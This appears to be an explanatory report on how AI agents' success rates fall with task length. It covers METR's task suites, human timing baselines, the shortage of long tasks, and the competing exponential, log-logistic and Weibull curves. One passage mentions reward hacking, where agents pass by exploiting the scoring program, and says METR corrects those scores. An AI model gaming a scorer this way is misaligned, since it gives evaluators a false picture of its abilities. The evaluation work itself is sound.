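# Too few long tasks: why the data cannot yet settle how AI agents' success declines with task length

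## What does a success curve for an AI agent measure?

An AI agent is a language model with tools and a control loop that let it run commands, read the output and keep working until it submits an answer. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A success curve describes this decline by giving an agent's probability of success as a function of task length, the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

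Most of the data on such curves comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of that spring succeeded almost every time on tasks under 4 minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about 4 hours. METR sums up each agent's curve in one number, the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

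*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019, starting from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking this figure literally. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continues, agents will reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

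### From timed tasks to a fitted curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions, a way to submit a solution and a program that scores it. Automatic scoring makes it practical to test many agents many times on the same tasks. It also limits the suite to self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, which a lot of real work lacks.

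METR measures a task's length by paying people to do it and timing them. These contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. A typical task has about four baselines, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data by two statisticians at UC Berkeley. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable baselines and used an expert's estimate of the task's length instead.

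METR discards the failed attempts and combines the successful ones by their geometric mean, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean keeps a single very slow attempt from dominating the result. Thomas Kwa estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. He added that task lengths would also rise if METR counted a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

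The resulting task lengths reflect how long a capable newcomer would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates, compares the contractors to a new hire or a freelancer with little or no prior context. Someone who already knows the project may be far quicker. When METR had contractors and maintainers fix issues in its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

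Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. For the original paper, METR ran each agent about eight times per task; it now makes six independent runs. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks naturally have only these two outcomes. For tasks with a numerical score, METR sets a threshold at human performance, usually the target score that the human contractors were trying to reach, and counts partial progress below it as failure. METR's staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program or the environment without doing the intended work. They correct the scores of those runs.

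The last step is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity, here the logarithm of task length. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two. For each agent, METR estimates the 50% horizon, which sets the curve's position, and how steeply the curve falls.

This shape is easiest to follow in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On METR's curve, every doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The odds of success are four to one at the 80% horizon and even at the 50% horizon. From 15 to 59 minutes is almost exactly two doublings, so each doubling roughly halves this agent's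 odds.

Before fitting the curve, METR also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, because an agent that can do one of them can often do the rest. It groups these tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### The tasks in TH1.1

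METR released its first suite, TH1, in March 2025 with 170 tasks. Most of the recent estimates use its successor, TH1.1, released in January 2026. For TH1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. That left 228 tasks, which Nguyen and Fithian count as 79 families. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a third suite, TH2, which includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

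The 228 tasks of TH1.1 come from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | Single steps of software work, each taking a person seconds |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | Varied software tasks, from about a minute to about 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 5 | Research engineering in machine learning, all rated at 8 hours |

One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person 3 seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, judging by their names. In a mid-length task, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent has to write a Python program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In a task that takes a person 8 hours, the agent has to speed up a program that tests stock-trading strategies on past data. It has to write custom code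 for a graphics processor, keep everything working as before, and aim for a thirtyfold speedup.

METR wrote the very short tasks to place early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed every task longer than one minute, on the same scale as later models. Unlike the other tasks, they are single steps with no context to absorb. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between these tasks (SWAA) and the HCAST tasks. Part of the apparent effect of task length around one minute may therefore come from the change of source.

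### What the probability refers to

Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve formally by treating the suite as a sample from a large pool of tasks. For any task length t, the success curve p(t) is the agent's average chance of passing a task of that length drawn from the pool. The horizon at a success rate q is the length t at which p(t) equals q. This definition requires that the curve keeps falling as tasks get longer, since otherwise p(t) could equal q at more than one length.

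A success curve describes an agent on a particular pool of tasks, and the same agent can have a very different curve on another pool. In Kwa's note, horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates software by looking at the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Even among software tasks, agents do worse on "messy" ones, such as those with unclear feedback or a changing environment, than task length alone would predict.

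The definition also averages over tasks that may have little in common except their length. A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the other half. METR's results fall in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

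Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If the chance of success on each run depended only on the agent and the task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Running an agent again on the same task therefore adds much less information about the shape of the curve than running it on a new task of the same length.

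The same curve can be described by its hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, per unit of task length. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. If we treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task with another hour of similar work added, then a quarter of the runs that survive the first hour fail during the second, a hazard of about 25% per hour. Hazard rates come from the study of lifetimes and breakdowns, where observers can see when something fails. METR's pass/fail scores apply only to the finished work, so a hazard rate computed from them compares tasks of different lengths and does not show when an agent went wrong within a single task.

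### Two misreadings of the horizon

In a 50% horizon of two hours, the two hours are the time a human expert would need for the task, which METR uses as a measure of difficulty. People often take the figure to mean that the agent can work by itself for two hours, but METR rejects this reading on its page. An agent that succeeds at such a task is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it has to look up less and often writes in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent could also run for days on a task that a person would finish in an hour, and METR would still count it as a one-hour task.

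Agents fail some tasks well below their 50% horizon and pass some well above it, so it is also a mistake to treat the horizon as a limit. OpenAI's o3, with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score in one passage as the longest task a model can complete, but later defines it correctly when explaining the method.

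The other misreading concerns what counts as a long task. METR reserves the term for coherent work that does not divide easily into independent pieces. Its model case is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would keep one person busy for a thousand hours, but METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. Searching a text of ten million words for a few particular sentences can be divided in the same way, so it does not count as a long task either.

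This rule makes long tasks expensive to produce, because nobody can make a month-long task by combining short ones from the existing suite. Someone has to design a month of connected work, write a program that can score the result, and ideally pay several people to spend a month doing it.

### The middle and the tails

The long tail of a success curve covers tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, and the short tail covers tasks much shorter than it. METR's curve can give estimates in both tails even where there is little data. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of success halved with each doubling of task length. Extending its curve to longer tasks gives a success rate of about 6% at 16 hours and about 0.6% at a working month, while extending it to shorter tasks gives a 99% horizon of roughly 36 seconds. These values follow from the two fitted numbers and the assumption that the odds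 keep changing at the same pace, and METR did not observe any of them.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately, as Kwa's note explains. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and can cross the 80% line at a shorter task length. The agent's 80% horizon may then fall because the agent improved on tasks many times longer than that horizon. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for this purpose, but thought in January 2026 that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of additional parameters.

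METR does not publish 99% horizons. Kwa estimated that measuring them properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

The evidence is therefore best around the middle of the curve, at task lengths where an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and where the suite has plenty of tasks. Many of people's questions concern the tails. A company deciding whether to hand over a project of several weeks needs to know the success rate on very long tasks, and so does anyone forecasting when agents could carry out months of research. An operator who needs a task to go right 98 or 99 times in 100 needs to know the shape of the curve at short task lengths. For the strongest agents,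 even the middle is becoming hard to measure, because their 50% horizons have moved up to lengths at which METR has few tasks and often only estimates of how long those tasks take. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. Several differently shaped curves fit the existing results about equally well, but they give very different success rates for a month-long task.

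## How few long tasks are there, and how well are their lengths known?

Results on long tasks would best distinguish these curves, but METR's suites contain few such tasks. TH1 had 14 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more. METR raised that number to 31 in TH1.1, still less than half the number of tasks that take under a minute.

| Task length | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
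| Under 1 minute | 66 | 66 |
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 90 | 131 |
| 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more that have human baselines | 6 | 5 |

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 have an estimated length of 16 hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours, as Alex Barry noted in a March 2026 analysis for METR. A working month is more than five times as long as that, so any success rate for month-long tasks comes from extending a curve far beyond the data. Barry added that tasks also differ in topic and messiness, so the results at a given length depend heavily on which kinds of task are common there.

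In 2025, the shortage already showed at much shorter lengths. The leading agents' 50% horizons that year were mostly between 1 and 4 hours, so tasks in this range mattered most for METR's estimates. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, counted 14 such tasks in TH1, only 6 of them longer than 2 hours. Most of those 6 came from capture-the-flag contests, cybersecurity exercises in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of about 60% on tasks of 1 to 2 hours and failed every task of 2 to 4 hours. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training its model in cybersecurity because people can misuse those skills. This is a guess, and six tasks are too few to check it. Since the longer tasks were also mostly about cybersecurity, nobody can tell whether their length or their subject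 caused the failures.

METR kept TH1 small on purpose, as one of its researchers explained in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a 2025 critique by someone who had written one of the tasks. METR mainly wanted to find out how fast horizons had grown since 2019, which required a wide spread of task lengths more than many tasks at any one length. Good tasks are also very expensive to create, so METR made about the fewest that would give acceptable error bars. The contributor had tried repeating the analysis with only the 32 tasks that METR classed as fully private. The researcher replied that with so few tasks it was hard to tell even whether longer tasks are more difficult, at least for lengths under an hour.

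In January 2026, Kwa wrote in his note for METR that the suite's size had originally been fine but was becoming a problem, because METR lacked tasks of 2 hours or more for testing future models. TH1.1 helped only briefly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest agents pass so many of its tasks that few remain to tell them apart.

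### Where the lengths come from

METR also knows the least about the lengths of its longest tasks. In TH1, Kwa and colleagues relied on estimates for the lengths of 21 tasks, or about one in eight. For TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated lengths at 29%. Among tasks of 8 hours or more, 26 out of 31 lengths are estimates, compared with about a fifth among shorter tasks.

METR more than doubled the number of long tasks between the two suites, but the number with baselines fell from 6 to 5. A statistician who works with METR said that about 5 in 30 of the longest tasks have baselines, and was surprised that critics did not bring this up more often. The shortage of baselines will get worse as tasks become longer and harder to time.

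Even those 5 lengths may not be completion times. TH1.1 has 5 RE-Bench tasks, all with a fixed rating of 8 hours. METR gave people 8 hours to get the best score they could on these tasks, instead of measuring how long they needed to finish, and set the passing mark at the average score of those who had worked for 7 to 9 hours. METR's usual sessions also ended at about 8 hours, so the 5 long tasks with baselines are probably the RE-Bench tasks. If so, TH1.1 has no task of 8 hours or more whose length comes from timing people until they finished. METR has also published all 5 RE-Bench tasks with solutions, although it asks developers not to train on them.

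METR estimated the lengths of the other long tasks from whatever evidence it had. This could be an expert's judgement, the lengths of similar tasks that had baselines, or the time someone took in a quality check, which has looser conditions than a baseline.

One of these estimates rests mainly on the hours that a tester reported to METR, according to the person who contributed the task, because no contractor ever completed it in a baseline. The contributor had to recruit and manage the tester, and both earned more if the reported number was higher. The contributor trusted the tester's honesty but was uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also oddly list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours. Because these two entries are variants of a single task, they add less to the small stock of long tasks than two unrelated ones would.

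METR does correct its figures. Between TH1 and TH1.1, it changed the recorded lengths of 26 tasks.

### How large the errors are

Barry estimated the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates METR made before anyone had completed a task with the baselines that came later. The results suggest that 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of about 4. The true length is the typical time for the people METR hires. Nobody can observe this directly, so Barry used the geometric mean of the baselines instead.

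When several people complete a task, the errors in their baselines partly cancel out. If those errors are independent, as Barry assumes, the geometric mean of four successful baselines will be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. This averaging doesn't help when METR estimates a task's length instead. One in five of those estimates is off by more than a factor of 4, which for a task estimated at 16 hours means a true length below 4 hours or above 64 hours.

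For the longest tasks, even the factor of 4 is uncertain. Barry could only check estimates for tasks that someone had later completed in a baseline, and very few of those are long. In the baselines, Barry saw no clear sign that the errors grow or shrink with task length. But there is almost no evidence on whether experts can judge a 20-hour task as well as a 2-hour task.

These errors did little harm to METR's original purpose. As Kwa pointed out, the lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors by a factor of 3 or 4 barely affect a trend across the whole range. The task contributor ran a similar check in 2025, leaving out every task with an estimated length, and found that the forecast for month-long tasks hardly changed. One likely reason is that agents at the time failed most of the tasks with estimated lengths. If an agent fails a task far beyond its horizon, the fitted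 curve is much the same whether the task takes 10 hours or 20. Now that agents pass many of these tasks, errors in the task lengths directly affect the strongest agents' horizons.

### Why the longest lengths are probably too high

Barry expects most of the longest tasks to be shorter than METR's figures for them. The highest values in any set of noisy measurements tend to be overestimates, because they are often high partly due to error.

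Suppose that 40 tasks really take 6 hours and 4 take 24 hours. Suppose that one estimate in ten is four times too high, one in ten is four times too low, and the rest are correct. Then 4 of the 6-hour tasks will appear in the data as 24-hour tasks, alongside about 3 of the real ones. More than half of the apparent 24-hour tasks would actually take 6 hours, even though estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The effect is strongest where long tasks are rare compared with medium ones, as they are in METR's suites.

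Lengths based on baselines are also biased in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues report that people often failed more than half of the time on longer tasks. If slow workers run out of time or give up, the average mostly reflects the fast ones. The task contributor illustrated this with two imaginary tasks, one taking people 1 to 10 hours and the other 1 to 100 hours. With an 8-hour limit, the successful attempts at both tasks would have about the same average. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues thought in 2025 that their figures for long tasks might be too low.

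ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failed attempts into account, which raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR's harder tasks may have gone to its stronger contractors, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average contractor. Outsiders cannot check this with the public data.

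For the longest tasks in TH1.1, Barry's argument probably matters more. Almost none of their lengths are based on successful baselines, so leaving out failures can affect them only indirectly, for example when METR bases an estimate on a similar task that has baselines. Barry still thinks that several tasks in the suite take 8 hours or more, but it is hard to know which ones, and how much longer than 8 hours they take.

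### Why long tasks are scarce

Long tasks are hard to time. METR paid its contractors for up to 8 hours per task, so a task that takes most people longer than that would rarely get a successful baseline.

Many contractors also stopped well before the limit. For TH1, 286 of the 558 baselines METR collected on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks were successful. On the tasks of under a minute, which METR's own employees did, 236 of 249 were successful. The payment scheme was partly responsible, because METR paid bonuses for success and contractors who were stuck could therefore earn more by making a quick guess or giving up, then moving on to a task that suited them better. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon for the contractors in the same way as for agents and got only about 1.5 hours. They had expected about 8 hours, and they consider the lower figure an artefact of the incentives.

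The cost of baselines rises quickly with task length. All the baselines for TH1 took 2,529 hours, and METR spent over $150,000 on them, excluding payments to task contributors and software costs. If four people each spent a working month on a single task, that would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the TH1 total. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR would need twice as many hours to get four successful baselines.

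Suitable long tasks are also hard to find. Every task in the suite is self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve collaboration, as Kwa's note points out. A test with no colleagues or manager would leave out much of what makes such projects difficult. If METR included a manager, it would have to decide how much feedback to give the agent, and Kwa sees no right answer. Different reasonable choices could produce quite different horizons.

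Automatic scoring leaves out much open-ended work. It may also make METR's tasks easier for agents than real work of the same length, because AI companies train their models extensively by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, which Kwa considers hard.

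Very few of the tasks carry a severe penalty for a single mistake, partly because baselines for such tasks would require more human attempts and so cost more. In a real project, one bad mistake can ruin weeks of work. A suite that mostly lacks such tasks could make long projects look easier for agents than they are.

METR tries to write tasks that agents cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Agents' horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, though. METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but agents seem to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

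### The dispute over adding more tasks

Some critics think METR could easily solve the problem. In April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon, a group of them asked why METR did not add more long tasks. They pointed out that Opus 4.6 had a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of under 4 minutes, and that these results are almost no help in estimating the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. They called for tasks of 16 hours to 5 days. They argued that METR had the money, and wondered whether it had trouble hiring people to design tasks or had not made this a priority.

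METR staff agreed that the shortage was a problem. One of them wrote that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was best described as beyond what TH1.1 could accurately measure. They were already working on longer tasks but did not think the shortage would be easy to fix, and money was not the only obstacle. MirrorCode, for example, was less representative of the existing suite than they had hoped.

According to another reply, researchers had spent several person-years on the baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, and the set was still incomplete. The reply predicted that making and timing tasks would become exponentially harder, while the results would become less meaningful, in part because most work that takes people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained. At some point, it might no longer be worth measuring horizons in the original way.

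The critics are right about which lengths need more tasks. More money could help with tasks of a few days, since METR could pay contractors for longer sessions and give them more reason to keep going. The obstacles that METR's staff describe are more serious for tasks of several weeks. Much longer tasks came only with Kinniment and colleagues' TH2, ten months after TH1.1.

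## Where do the exponential, logistic and Weibull curves disagree?

Most of the debate about success on longer tasks concerns three curves. METR uses a logistic curve. Toby Ord proposed a simpler exponential curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Hamilton tried a Weibull curve, which is standard in the study of lifetimes and includes the exponential curve as a special case, in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents* (2026). The three curves give similar success rates near an agent's 50% horizon, but they differ on tasks many times longer than that and on the very short tasks that an agent should almost never fail.

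### The three formulas

The table gives each curve's success rate for a task of length t. The agent's 50% horizon is h, in the same unit as t, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Curve | Success rate | Hazard rate | Effect of doubling the task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/h) | ln 2 / h | Squares the success rate |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) | (b/t) × (t/h)^b / (1 + (t/h)^b) | Divides the odds of success by 2^b |
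| Weibull | 2^(−(t/h)^k) | (k × ln 2 / h) × (t/h)^(k − 1) | Raises the success rate to the power 2^k |

Statisticians call METR's curve log-logistic when they plot it against task length itself. All three formulas give 50% when t equals h. The exponential curve's only adjustable number is h, while the other two each have a second number, b or k, that sets how steeply success falls.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. It is constant on the exponential curve. On the Weibull curve, it falls with task length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At k = 1, the Weibull curve is exponential. On the log-logistic curve, the hazard rate falls throughout if b is 1 or less. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that it first rises and then falls if b is above 1.

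The ratio between an agent's 80% and 50% horizons shows which case applies. On the exponential curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (0.32), because three stretches with an 80% chance of success each give about a 50% chance overall. A smaller ratio means a k below 1 on the Weibull curve, and a ratio below a quarter means a b below 1 on the log-logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons, which points to falling hazards for most agents. But they read both horizons off the log-logistic curve, so the ratio is not independent evidence against the exponential curve.

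### Why choose one curve over another?

Ord's case for the exponential curve assumes that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The subtasks can differ in length, because Ord assumes only that the total length determines the chance of success. A 60-minute task is then as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. Only an exponential curve has this property. It makes an agent's 50% horizon work like a radioactive half-life, so however far the agent has got, it has a 50% chance of completing another stretch of that length without failing.

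Ord also argued from simplicity, since the exponential curve needs one number per agent and METR's logistic curve needs two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical puzzles, notes that the logistic curve is more flexible but needs an extra number for each model. Ord offered the exponential curve as a rough regularity and a baseline from which to measure departures, and did not claim that the hazard is exactly constant.

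The chain argument is weaker for agents that can repair their own mistakes, since an agent can introduce a bug early, fix it later and still complete the task. Ord noted that a good exponential fit would suggest that agents are bad at such repairs, but agents have improved at them. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 agent came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1 model.

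METR bases its logistic curve on item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised exams, rather than on the steps in a task. In that theory, every question has a difficulty and every person has an ability, and the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. Exam designers usually estimate both from people's answers. Kwa and colleagues instead define a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time people need for it, so they only have to estimate the agent's ability, which equals the logarithm of its 50% horizon. The horizon is therefore measured in minutes or hours and does not depend on which other agents METR has tested.

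The logarithm also makes METR's curve much more favourable on long tasks. By METR's measure, going from 40 to 160 hours adds as much difficulty as going from 1 hour to 4. In Ord's chain, the 160-hour task has 120 more hours in which something can go wrong.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* argues for the logistic curve by citing its use in exam design and S-shaped trends in benchmark scores. This does little to favor it over the other two curves, because they are also S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR grants that the data are noisy enough to be consistent with other relationships, and that Ord's exponential curve follows if longer tasks simply have more steps that an agent must complete.

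Hamilton chose the Weibull curve because he found a constant hazard implausible. His essay's title refers to Richard Peto's observation that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people and live longer, but do not get cancer a thousand times as often. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways to correct errors. People's risk of death is also high in infancy and then low for decades. An agent might likewise fail mostly at the start, for example by misunderstanding the task, and be fairly safe after that. A Weibull curve with k below 1 describes this pattern. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task were constant.

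Hamilton also objects that the logistic curve makes failures on easy tasks vanish too quickly, when even the best systems have some background rate of random error. This is a fair criticism of METR's curve, but it applies to the Weibull curve too. On both curves, the failure rate shrinks towards zero as tasks get shorter, though more slowly on the Weibull curve with the usual values of b and k.

Ord changed his mind because of Hamilton's results, and accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. They do better than his original exponential curve predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The exponential curve remains useful as a simple baseline, but the main choice is now between the log-logistic and Weibull curves, which fit the existing results about equally well.

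### Two versions of METR's slope

The slope a source reports may not be the one used in the log-logistic formula. Many analyses, including Nguyen and Fithian's, write METR's regression with base-2 logarithms of task length, so the slope is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds for each doubling of task length. METR uses this version when it equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds per doubling, and when it gives the average slope on its own suite as roughly 0.6.

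In the formula above, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^b. Dividing the slope per doubling by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives b, so a slope of 0.6 corresponds to a b of about 0.87. Each doubling then divides the odds by about 1.8.

The mistake is easy to make because both versions are often called β. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p, h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b), which works only with b. Using 0.6 instead of 0.87 makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon, rather than a fifth, and makes the 99% horizon about ten times too short.

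### An agent with a 4-hour horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, a fifth as long. The log-logistic curve passes through both points if b is about 0.86, which is almost exactly METR's average, and the Weibull curve does if k is about 0.70. The exponential curve can match only one of the two points. If it matches the 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is 77 minutes.

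| Task length | Exponential | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 36% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% | 16% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 12% | 3% |
| 160 hours | Practically zero | 4% | 0.01% |

From 48 minutes to 8 hours, the log-logistic and Weibull curves are never more than 4 percentage points apart. At 16 hours the gap is 7 points. At 40 hours, a normal working week, the log-logistic success rate is four times the Weibull rate, and at 160 hours it is more than 400 times as high. If a company gave this agent 100 different projects that each take a person four weeks (160 hours), it should expect about four successes under the log-logistic curve and none under either of the others.

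The curves separate because their hazard rates diverge as tasks get longer. At a task length of 1 hour, the rates are almost the same: 17% per hour on the exponential curve, 20% on the log-logistic curve and 18% on the Weibull curve. The exponential rate stays at 17% for longer tasks, but the Weibull rate falls to 6% at 40 hours and 4% at 160 hours, and the log-logistic rate falls to 2% at 40 hours and 0.5% at 160 hours.

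Both two-parameter curves are therefore heavy-tailed, meaning that success on long tasks falls more slowly than on an exponential curve, but the log-logistic tail is much heavier. Far beyond the 50% horizon, the log-logistic hazard is close to b divided by the task length, so each further doubling of length leaves a little more than half of the successes, whether from 40 to 80 hours or from 80 to 160. On the Weibull curve, the first doubling leaves about 11% of the successes, and the second leaves about 3% of those.

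The curves differ just as much in how long a task can be before success becomes rare. For an agent that fails half of its 4-hour tasks, the success rate drops to 10% at 13 hours on the exponential curve, 22 hours on the Weibull curve and 51 hours on the log-logistic curve. It drops to 1% at 27 hours, 59 hours and 830 hours (about five working months) respectively.

Small errors in the slope also change the Weibull estimate much more than the log-logistic one. If k is 0.60 instead of 0.70, the Weibull success rate at 160 hours rises from about 0.01% to about 0.2%. Lowering b by the same amount raises the log-logistic rate only from 4% to about 6%. The log-logistic estimate may therefore look more secure than it is, because it is stable only as long as the curve has the right shape, and the shape is the main thing in doubt. METR says that the data do not meaningfully constrain this end of its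 curve.

The true success rate could also lie outside the range of values in the table. METR tried a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails at both ends. Fitted through the same two points, it gives a success rate of about 10% at 160 hours. The curve looks ordinary between 48 minutes and 4 hours, but it gives a 99% horizon of about a trillionth of a second, which is not credible.

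### The dispute over 99% horizons

At the short end, the order of the curves changes. The exponential curve is the most pessimistic about long tasks, but it is the most optimistic about short ones. The Weibull curve is more pessimistic than the log-logistic curve at both ends. For the same agent, the formulas give these horizons:

| Success rate | Exponential | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
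| 90% | 36 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 70 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 99.9% | 21 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

Cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires tasks about 10 times shorter on the exponential curve, 14 times shorter on this log-logistic curve and 26 times shorter on this Weibull curve. The log-logistic and Weibull horizons therefore move further apart as the required success rate rises. They almost agree at 90%, but the Weibull horizon is half as long as the log-logistic one at 99% and less than a third as long at 99.9%.

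Ord reports a much larger gap between the curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. This is consistent with the example, in which both curves have to pass through the same 80% horizon. In a real fit, each curve has the slope that best fits all the tasks, so the two can already differ at 80%.

If the Weibull curve's k drops to 0.6, which Ord gives as the typical fitted value, while its 50% horizon stays at 4 hours, its 99% horizon shrinks from 35 to 12 seconds. The log-logistic curve's 99% horizon, which doesn't change, is then almost 6 times as long as the Weibull curve's instead of twice as long. With a k of 0.51, it is about 20 times as long, and the Weibull curve's 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 26.

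A few successes on tasks far beyond an agent's 50% horizon can lower the Weibull curve's fitted k. Because k sets the curve's steepness for both short and long tasks, as the slope does on METR's logistic curve, lowering it also makes the curve predict more failures on short tasks. Surprising failures on easy tasks can lower k too.

Hamilton also writes that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter than the log-logistic one at one success rate and 100 times shorter at another, but gives both rates as 99.9%, so at least one must be a misprint. The formulas cannot show which, because the ratios depend on the fitted slopes.

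Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering any data. He adds that it may be more important that nobody knows which curve is right, which leaves 99% horizons deeply uncertain. Hamilton also finds the Weibull curve more natural but recommends staying agnostic. Their preference rests on an analogy with lifetimes and METR's on an analogy with exams, but neither analogy is strong enough to settle a twentyfold difference.

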